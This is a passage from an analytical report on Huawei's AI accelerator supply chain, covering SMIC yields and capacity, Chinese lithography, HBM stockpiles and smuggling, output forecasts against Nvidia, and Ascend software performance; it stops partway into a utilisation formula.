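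Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, cut open the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest process, N+3. Its transistors sit on thin upright fins of silicon 32 nanometres apart. SMIC probably prints lines 128 nanometres apart and then quadruples their density to make these fins. The finest wires, at a pitch of 32.5 nanometres, also need quadrupling. The next two wiring layers, at 38 and 40 nanometres, are just coarse enough for doubling.

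This method produces only long, unbroken lines. SMIC needs further exposures to cut them into the short pieces a circuit requires, and each exposure must line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. A misplaced cut can break a wire or leave two wires joined. Every extra coating, etching and exposure step also increases the chance that a stray particle will ruin a die.

Throughput falls because each wafer returns to the lithography machine more often. For example, a machine that can make 100,000 exposures a month could process about 3,300 wafers if each needs 30 exposures across all its layers, but only 2,000 if each needs 50. The extra steps also lengthen the cycle time (how long a wafer takes to pass through the factory), so engineers wait longer to learn whether a change has raised the yield. SMIC does not publish its cycle times. For its modelling, Epoch AI assumes five months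 from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip, but this is not a measurement of SMIC.

Transistor density shows how far SMIC has come with these methods. The figures for N3P, the TSMC process Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips, are from Epoch AI, and the rest are from Ahmad and Wagner.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | In production |
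| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In production |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Projected |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Projected |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | In production |

SMIC has matched an older TSMC process but reaches only half the density of N3P. Ahmad and Wagner think N+4 is feasible with DUV machines, though SMIC would have to move more layers from double to quadruple patterning and would probably take longer to develop it than N+3. N+5 would also require SMIC to move some of the wiring to the back of the wafer, which it has never done in production.

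Similar density does not guarantee similar efficiency. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Some of that difference comes from Huawei's core design and some from the process, but this comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

### What a teardown can establish

Teardowns are the best evidence on SMIC's technology because they rely on measurements of products anyone can buy. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the Kirin 9030's process as an improved 7-nanometre one, significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. Before the chip came out, observers had speculated that it would be a 5-nanometre chip. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructed the whole set of masks, the patterned plates through which lithography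 machines expose each layer. The number of masks indirectly indicates cost, since each mask means another pass through a lithography machine.

A teardown cannot measure yield, because phones on sale contain only dies that passed testing. SMIC might have discarded one die for every good one, or nine. A few phones also cannot show how many wafers SMIC processes in a month. Cross-sections provide little evidence of which machines SMIC used. Ahmad and Wagner could distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but they did not try to tell from their images whether a foundry had used EUV on a given layer.

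### Yield and die size

If defects fall at random across a wafer, the fraction of dies with none is:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Here Y is the yield, A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. Epoch AI uses the example of the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² phone chip, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. This implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table uses the same defect density for larger dies on a standard 300 mm wafer.

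| Die | Area | Yield | Dies that fit on a wafer | Flawless dies per wafer | Yield if one faulty core is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | 460 | 320 | 90% |
| Ascend 950 (one of two) | 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 | 65% |
| Ascend 910C (one of two) | 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 | 42% |
| Near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 | 33% |

At this defect density, a wafer would supply 25 pairs of dies for the Ascend 950 but only 7 for the 910C. With smaller dies, Huawei gives up some computing power per chip but gets more than three times as many chips per wafer. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* also identifies joining small dies with advanced packaging as a way for Chinese designers to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

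The penalty for large dies is smaller in practice because an accelerator contains many copies of the same core, and a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip with slightly less computing power. Nvidia does this too, and the main version of its H100 uses 132 of the die's 144 processor blocks. The last column of the table gives yields if cores cover 80% of the die and a buyer will accept one faulty core. The yield of a 400 mm² die then rises from 35% to 65%.

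Real defects also tend to cluster, which leaves more large dies untouched than the formula predicts. But misaligned layers may ruin whole regions of a wafer, and the formula does not account for these faults.

The 70% yield for phone chips is an assumption, and it affects the estimate more than any of these refinements. If half of the phone chips worked, the yield of a 400 mm² die would be 13%, and if 90% worked, it would be 74%.

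### Estimates of SMIC's yield and capacity

The published yield figures are weak evidence. One comes from a press report reposted on SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, before SMIC had begun full-scale 5-nanometre production. The report also included a forecast that SMIC would charge about 50% more than TSMC. Another figure comes from an online tipster quoted by Wccftech, a technology news site, and a second tipster in the same article said it was made up. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) describes SMIC's 7-nanometre yields as poor and blames immature processes, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies.

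Estimates of wafer capacity are better supported. Patel and colleagues model SMIC's factories and call their own figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays figures for China as a whole that Nikkei got from anonymous sources.

| Source | Date | Basis | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Assumption for a worked example | 70% yield for a phone chip |
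| SemiWiki | – | Reposted press report | About 30% yield at 5 nm |
| Wccftech | – | Disputed tip | 60–70% yield at 5 nm |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | Supply-chain model | 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027 |
| TrendForce | February 2026 | Anonymous sources | Fewer than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years |

A yield figure means little without the die size. If a 30% yield applied to dies as large as the 910C's, SMIC would have fewer defects than Epoch AI assumes, and 78% of its phone chips would work. If it applied to phone chips instead, only about 3% of 400 mm² dies would be free of defects.

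The two capacity estimates may partly measure different things, such as installed machines versus actual output. Neither can be checked against SMIC's accounts, which do not separate wafers made on advanced processes from those made on older ones. TrendForce reports that SMIC added about 50,000 wafers a month of 300-millimetre capacity in 2025 and expected to add about 40,000 more in 2026, but much of this could be for older processes.

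The disagreement matters because phone chips and accelerators draw on the same supply of wafers. If each of the 46.7 million phones that Huawei shipped in China in 2025 contained a chip the size of the Kirin 9020, and 70% of the chips worked, phones would take about 12,000 wafers a month. With a total of 20,000 wafers a month, that would leave 8,000 for everything else, enough for about 2.4 million pairs of Ascend 950 dies a year. If only half of the phone chips worked, phones would need 17,000 wafers a month, and the remaining 3,000 would supply only about 350,000 pairs a year. With 45,000 wafers a month, even these low yields would leave enough for more than 3 million pairs.

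For comparison, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. A shortage of SMIC logic dies would therefore limit production if SMIC's yields and capacity are both near the low end of the estimates, but probably not otherwise. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have enough capacity by the end of 2025, and expected memory to become the bottleneck. They also noted that SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend, so Huawei could free up more by making fewer phones.

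Huawei's domestic competitors may already be short of wafers. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, consider SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. Other factories may ease the shortage. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei is building its own factories. Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022.

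### Chinese lithography machines and other tools

Most of this expansion depends on foreign machines. Patel and colleagues explain that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted new American restrictions six months late or not at all, so Chinese firms could rush to order years' worth of equipment. In September 2025, ASML could still sell China one DUV model capable of 7-nanometre work, including to some SMIC sites.

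Chinese companies have made more progress with other tools. James (2026) reports in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese makers of etching and deposition machines now outsell KLA, a large American toolmaker. SMIC's method of double and quadruple patterning relies heavily on etching and deposition, the steps where Chinese suppliers are strongest, but it still needs a lithography machine for every exposure.

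China began producing its own immersion DUV machines in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Immersion machines, which put a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, are the type SMIC needs for 7-nanometre chips. James puts the production target at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. If each Chinese machine made 100,000 exposures a month and each wafer needed 50, five machines would support 10,000 wafers a month. Going from 20,000 wafers a month to the reported target of 100,000 would then require 40 more machines, which would take eight years to build. China can reach 100,000 within two years only if the factories already have imported machines or can still get them.

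The leading Chinese machine also depends on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that SMIC and Huawei are testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company. Its projection lenses come from Germany's Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. A factory that bought this machine would appear to have replaced a Dutch import but would still depend on German lenses, which Yuliangsheng may struggle to obtain in quantity.

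A toolmaker needs customers who will run its machines in production, report faults and wait for repairs. Foundries have little reason to volunteer, because an unproven machine can lower their yields. Requiring foundries to buy Chinese tools can overcome that reluctance, but they then lose dies while the toolmaker learns. Huawei is now applying some of this pressure itself. According to the Financial Times report, it is investing in lithography suppliers and helping them get their machines into factories, including SMIC's. An analyst at the investment firm Bernstein compared its role to project management. This could shorten the testing phase considerably, since Huawei both invests in the toolmakers and is the main customer for the chips.

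EUV is much further away. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). That month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company claims 90% of it is domestic and that mass production is three to five years away. ASML's first machines for volume production had sources of about 250 watts. A weaker source takes longer to expose each wafer, so a machine with a 15-watt source would be far too slow for a commercial factory.

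Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors and moving stages. James reports that a Chinese EUV prototype exists but has produced no chips. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said that China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He and another South Korean professor think such announcements serve partly to attract funding and to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless. Epoch AI is somewhat less pessimistic and expects domestic advanced lithography only after 2030.

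### Stacking logic dies

Huawei plans to raise density without EUV by stacking one layer of logic on another. Huawei (2026) calls this LogicFolding and scheduled the first phone processor to use it for autumn 2026. Designers split a circuit between two dies and use hybrid bonding to join them face to face through tiny copper pads. A signal that would have crossed a wide die can then take a short vertical path, which saves time and power. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026) reports that the pads must be less than 2 micrometres apart and the dies aligned to within half a micrometre.

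Huawei says folding raises density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre in one generation. The company also reports a 41% improvement in power efficiency and a 13% higher top clock speed. It expects to reach a density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

These densities are not comparable with a foundry's because Huawei adds up the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that its 2031 target is about 295 million if transistors are counted the usual way, still with both layers added together. On the same basis, AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks dies from two newer TSMC processes, would reach 460 million in 2026. TechInsights' *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* also finds little new in the idea and points to problems with cost, heat and design software. Huawei acknowledges the heat and software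 problems.

The technique will take longer to reach accelerators. Epoch AI expects the first folded Ascend in 2030, after several generations of phone chips. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an accelerator draws hundreds, and a second layer makes the heat harder to remove. Yield is another obstacle. If SMIC bonds whole wafers without sorting the dies first, a stack works only when both of its dies do. At Epoch AI's assumed defect density, and even if bonding never failed, about half of the phone-chip stacks would work, but only 12% of stacks made from two 400 mm² dies would. To get half of those larger stacks to work, SMIC would have to cut its defect density by two thirds, to a level at which 89% of unstacked phone chips would be free of defects.

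China has access to much of the equipment. Epoch AI found that American controls do not cover most of the machines for aligning and bonding wafers, although they cover some machines that make the vertical connections. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. YMTC already bonds flash memory wafers in volume, but memory runs cooler and tolerates defects better than logic.

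Even if the stacking works, it will not ease a wafer shortage. A chip with two full layers uses twice as much wafer area as a single-layer chip with the same footprint, so SMIC would need about twice as many exposures to make the same number of Ascend chips.

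## Models of total output: memory shortage, stockpiles and chip performance

Huawei can probably get more logic dies than it has memory to match. Analysts forecasting its accelerator output therefore have to count each part separately and find which one runs out first. They then multiply the number of finished chips by the speed of each to estimate total computing power.

### The bottleneck method

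The forecaster estimates the yearly supply of each part and divides it by the number that one accelerator needs. The smallest result sets the limit:

accelerators = y × min(D/d, M/m, P)

Here D is the supply of working logic dies and d is the number in each accelerator. M and m are the same figures for HBM stacks, P is the number of packages that plants can assemble, and y is the fraction of those packages that work. Multiplying the result by each accelerator's speed in H100e gives the total computing power.

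An Ascend 910C, for example, needs two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could get enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910B. But they expected it to ship only 805,000 Ascends, 653,000 of them 910Cs, because it did not have enough HBM.

If a company uses several kinds of memory, each kind has its own limit, and the forecaster adds up the results.

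### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The unit counts in the table below and the total of 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) also come from Epoch AI. The other H100e figures are based on counting each Ascend 950 as half an H100e, which leaves about 0.8 H100e for each 910C.

| Source of memory | Chip | Units | H100e |
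|---|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chinese HBM supports about 14% of this computing power, and foreign HBM supports 43%. The rest comes from the 950PR, whose slower memory suits it mainly to prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

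Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Nvidia would make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip would be nearly seven times as fast. Huawei's total computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei. These figures use the chips' rated speeds, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes the gap larger in practice.

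The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This supports Epoch AI's total, but half the units in that total are based on another press report about Huawei's plans. Huawei may ship more or fewer 950PRs than planned.

### Stockpiled dies and memory

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought them through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each. The 2024 and 2025 shipments together needed about two million dies, before losses in assembly, so the TSMC stock could have covered both years even if SMIC had made none. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected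 the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of 2026.

China's HBM stockpile was even larger. Samsung alone shipped 11.4 million stacks to China, seven million of them in the few weeks between the announcement of the US controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Shipments from other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

Epoch AI estimates what remained at the start of 2026 as follows:

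1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes.
2. It then made 300,000 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each. If 80% of packages worked, this used about 122 million gigabytes.
3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes could supply 280,000 more 910Cs after the same losses.

Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei put smuggled HBM into some of its 2025 chips, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs. This brings the total to 430,000.

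The remainder is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei received 70% of the stockpile instead of 80%, it would have had enough left for only 150,000 910Cs in the third step, compared with 410,000 if it received 90%. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026, so this uncertainty matters much less for later years.

### Chinese HBM to 2028

Epoch AI bases its estimate of what Huawei could make without foreign HBM on the number of wafers CXMT uses for HBM. It takes these figures from *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), which forecasts that CXMT's HBM production will rise from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. It puts Huawei's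 share of CXMT's HBM at 75% in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers expand.

The timing of the increase makes a large difference. With Epoch AI's five-month lag between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip, chips finished in 2026 use wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If production rises steadily, CXMT would start roughly 100,000 wafers in that period, whereas multiplying the year-end rate of 30,000 a month by 12 would give 360,000.

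Each 950DT in the 2026 estimate has 32 memory dies, in four stacks of eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of CXMT's dies work and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, for an overall yield of about 25%. If a wafer holds 500 dies, a round number used for illustration, it would supply enough memory for about four 950DTs. Huawei's share of the CXMT wafers, plus all of XMC's, would then support about 260,000 finished chips after packaging losses, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000.

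Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support just under a million H100e a year at Huawei by 2028, about eight times as much as in 2026. Nvidia's output would quadruple to nearly 100 million H100e over the same period, so Huawei would still produce about 1% as much as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges, Nvidia would make more than 20 times as much as Huawei.

China's total would be somewhat higher than Huawei's. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, other Chinese designers would get about a third of all Chinese HBM in 2028. If their chips had as much computing power per gigabyte as Huawei's, China would make about 1.5 million H100e.

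### From a memory shortage to slower chips

Epoch AI compares Nvidia with a scenario in which Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. It splits the gap in total computing power into differences in how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power each gets per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7× | 9× |
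| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |
| Bandwidth per gigabyte of HBM | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

Multiplying the first row by the second gives each year's total gap in computing power. The memory gap shrinks because CXMT and XMC use more wafers for HBM and improve their yields. But Nvidia moves to chips that do far more calculation per gigabyte of memory, which cancels much of Huawei's gain.

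Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with the Ascend 960 in 2027 and again with the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process will probably add only about 20% to transistor density, so most of that fourfold gain has to come from putting more silicon in each package. Nvidia can also enlarge its packages, and it gets much denser silicon from TSMC. In 2028 Nvidia plans to stack logic dies made on a 1.6-nanometre process, two years before Huawei's first stacked Ascend.

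Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in speed per chip to grow from about 7 times today to 17.5 times in 2027. McGuire reached almost the same figure from the companies' 2025 roadmaps. The ratio depends on which chips are on sale at the time, since Nvidia's Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950 but about nine times as fast as the planned 960. The lag in years is steadier, since the Ascend 970 should come close to Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200's release.

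Huawei could get more computing power from scarce memory by giving each chip less of it. It would then need more logic dies for the same amount of HBM, and SMIC might become the bottleneck.

The 2028 comparison also depends on the design of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which is uncertain. Early reports put its memory at a terabyte, while recent ones put it as low as 192 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. At a terabyte per chip, Nvidia's supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips, and most of its advantage in computing power per gigabyte would disappear.

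Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on computing power. The 950DT has about a seventh of the B300's peak computing speed but half its memory bandwidth, because chip designers have generally found bandwidth harder to increase than computing power. Measured by bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth is more relevant for generating answers with a finished model, while computing power is more relevant for training.

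### An optimistic case for 2030

Epoch AI also considers a case where China expands memory production faster than analysts expect. Some estimates put the country's total DRAM capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month by the end of 2030. In this case, Epoch AI assumes two million, with 30% going to HBM. That would be 18 times the HBM capacity it expects at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030.

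That would be at least 13 times its output in 2026 and between half and four fifths of what Nvidia makes in 2026, but only 12% to 18% of the output Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. With 1.4 million wafers instead of two million, output would fall to roughly 8 to 13 million H100e.

This is a rough calculation. Huawei has not published specifications for the chip it would be making, so Epoch AI assumes that speed keeps doubling with each generation. It also assumes that memory remains the bottleneck, which may not be true at this scale. Output of 12 to 18 million H100e is equivalent to 24 to 36 million Ascend 950s. At the density of SMIC's next process and the yields in the earlier table for 400 mm² dies, Huawei would need about 35,000 to 100,000 logic wafers a month for that output. The upper end would use all the capacity China reportedly hopes to have within two years, leaving none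 for phones or other chip designers.

### How other models compare

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They estimated that CXMT would make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei could not make a million Ascends that year without more foreign HBM, but thought it could make more than five million if HBM were unlimited.

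Patel and colleagues' estimate for Chinese HBM almost matches Epoch AI's 240,000 chips. The two estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' work. Most of the difference in the totals comes from other memory. Patel and colleagues dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use it. Epoch AI also thinks the stockpile lasted longer.

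McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assumes how many chips Huawei will make rather than calculating it from the supply of parts. His median case has Huawei making 400,000 accelerators in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027, and his high case doubles each figure. In the high case, Huawei's computing power falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire calls his high figure for 2025, 800,000, twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already published an estimate of 805,000, so his high case is less extreme than he suggests. He credits SemiAnalysis with an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026.

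DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* (2026) forecasts that all Chinese vendors together will make 2.12 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136% from 2025, with Huawei making more than half. The increase implies a 2025 total of about 900,000. If Huawei made 805,000 that year, all other vendors would have made fewer than 100,000, so DIGITIMES probably counts fewer than 805,000 Huawei chips, perhaps because it excludes some older models.

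| Model | Published | Huawei's accelerators in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 250,000–300,000, with Chinese HBM only | – |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 1 million | 1–3% |
| McGuire, high case | December 2025 | 2 million | 4% |
| DIGITIMES | April 2026 | more than 1.06 million | – |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | under 4% |

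DIGITIMES estimates Chinese vendors' share of the world market at about 13%, much higher than the 4% figure. The 13% includes every Chinese vendor and probably counts units, so a slow chip counts as much as a fast one.

Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of two, even without the forecast that excludes foreign HBM. McGuire and Epoch AI both put the computing power of that output at a few per cent of Nvidia's, and doubling such a small share would still leave a large gap. The models are therefore better evidence of the gap with Nvidia than of whether Huawei will make one million or two million accelerators.

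### CXMT's progress since September 2026

Recent reports suggest that Epoch AI's figure for Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high. CXMT had reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei by October 2025 (Han and Li, *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*). At the end of August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making small quantities of the newer HBM3E. In late October, Reuters' *Exclusive-China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited a source who expected limited production to begin within two months. A month later, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume.

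HBM3E that CXMT starts making in November or December will go into very few accelerators before 2027. CXMT may have supplied some HBM3 earlier, but Wang and colleagues thought in June that it was still struggling to produce even eight-layer HBM3 reliably. If Chinese HBM contributed nothing in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall from 880,000 to about 760,000 H100e. The forecast for Chinese HBM alone would change much more, because it would start from almost zero.

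CXMT's HBM3E yield is also uncertain. Reuters' two sources put it at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. A 30% yield gives 50% more memory from each wafer than a 20% yield. One source said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests and would cost more than foreign HBM3E.

Taller stacks are harder to make because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 70% of eight-layer stacks survive assembly, about 59% of 12-layer stacks would survive at the same failure rate per layer. The Chinese packaging companies that help CXMT with stacking may therefore limit supply too, as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* points out.

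CXMT has commercial reasons to expand HBM slowly. Wang and colleagues report that ordinary DRAM is more profitable for it and yields more than three times as much memory per wafer. CXMT's prospectus for its stock-market listing did not mention HBM. The forecast by Wang and colleagues of 100,000 wafers a month in 2028 therefore assumes that the government will push CXMT towards HBM. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives a much higher current figure, with CXMT shifting about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3. This looks doubtful because CXMT's accounts show that ordinary DRAM brought in about 99% of its revenue in 2025.

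Other companies could add to the supply. YMTC plans to use half of a new factory for DRAM and to move into HBM assembly, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) relays claims that Huawei is building DRAM factories with SwaySure, a Shenzhen company. Huawei denies these claims.

The shortage is already raising prices. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers charged 20% to 50% more for their AI chips in September. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as chip supply tightened.

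### Smuggled HBM and Huawei's own design

Smuggling is the least certain part of Epoch AI's model. The model counts as smuggling any unusual rise in revenue at two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted HBM to China. It converts that extra revenue into memory at $15 per gigabyte and assumes that Huawei gets 80% of it. In 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that these distributors' trade had stopped but thought that other routes might remain open.

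In *HBM smuggling*, Stan (2026) relays The Information's account of one such route. American rules restrict HBM sold on its own, but whether a package containing HBM needs a licence depends on its processor. A smuggler can therefore have packaging companies attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to a processor too weak to need a licence. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp in the process. The account relies on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

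A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that an HBM3E stack now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At Epoch AI's price of $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack would cost $360. If the distributors' prices have risen as much as the broker's, the same revenue now represents less than a tenth as much memory, and Epoch AI's method would greatly overstate recent smuggling. Four stacks at the broker's price would cost about $16,000, close to the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for a complete 950DT.

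Epoch AI considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI calls this implausible even if the memory cost $40 billion, and at the broker's price it would cost several hundred billion.

Huawei nevertheless seems to expect to get more foreign memory. The Information reports that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This is hard to reconcile with a rapid switch to Chinese HBM.

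Huawei also sells accelerators with what it describes as its own HBM, but Downing notes that it has not named the manufacturer. Even if Huawei designed the memory, that does not show who made the DRAM dies inside it. *华为自研HBM突破封测瓶颈 昇腾产业链迎国产替代加速* (2026), from the investor news service 中财网, attributes the 950DT's bandwidth to this memory.

Huawei will present an HBM design at a conference in San Francisco in February 2027. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that the design has twice as many data connections in a given area as the HBM those companies now mass-produce, but not how close it is to commercial production. If Huawei can manufacture it, the design could narrow the bandwidth gap considerably. It would do less to increase the number of accelerators Huawei can make, because each stack would still need working DRAM dies from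 CXMT or another supplier.

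## Software and large systems: measured performance, training runs and deployments

The models of Huawei's output count chips at their rated speed, but real programs never reach it. How close they get depends on the software that translates an AI model into chip instructions and on the links that carry data between chips.

### What lies between a model and the chip

Developers usually write models in a framework such as PyTorch, which lets them describe a calculation without specifying how the hardware should do it. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe the layers of CANN that take over from there. CUDA has similar layers, but developers who switch have much more work to do at some of them than at others:

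| Layer | Job | Huawei's version | Work needed to switch from CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model | PyTorch with an Ascend adapter | Little |
| Compiler | Merges and schedules operations | Graph Engine | Little for standard models |
| Kernels | Carry out each operation on the chip | CANN's operator libraries | Rewriting and retuning every custom kernel |
| Communication library | Moves data between chips | HCCL | Finding a new way to split the model among chips |

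Zuo and colleagues, most of whom work for Huawei, say that developers need to change very little code. That is plausible for a model built from standard operations, because Huawei has already written the kernels for them. A model with new operations needs new kernels, which are hard to write for Ascend.

On an Nvidia chip, a programmer writes instructions for one thread, and the hardware runs thousands of threads side by side, an approach called single instruction, multiple threads (SIMT). The Ascend 910 series instead applies each instruction to a whole block of numbers and has separate cores for multiplying matrices and for other calculations. The programmer must choose the size of each block, move it through several levels of memory and keep both kinds of core busy. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CANN Bench* that kernel tests written for CUDA therefore do not carry over to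 Ascend mechanically. The team, which works for Huawei, also calculated the fastest possible time for 1,060 test cases on an Ascend 910B. In 63% of them, moving data took longer than the calculations.

In *SLAI T-Rex*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect while training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs. Standard matrix multiplications kept the chips' matrix cores busy about 85% to 95% of the time. The model also uses sparse attention, a newer method that saves work by using only the most relevant parts of a long text. In its slowest kernel, the vector cores spent less than 10% of the time calculating and much of the rest fetching and storing scattered data. Sparse attention took up about a quarter of all calculation time. A single training step also launched more than 200,000 kernels, most of them lasting less than 20 microseconds, so the overhead of starting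 each one added up.

### How much of its rated speed a chip reaches

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak calculation speed that goes into useful work:

utilisation = (F × R) / (n × P)

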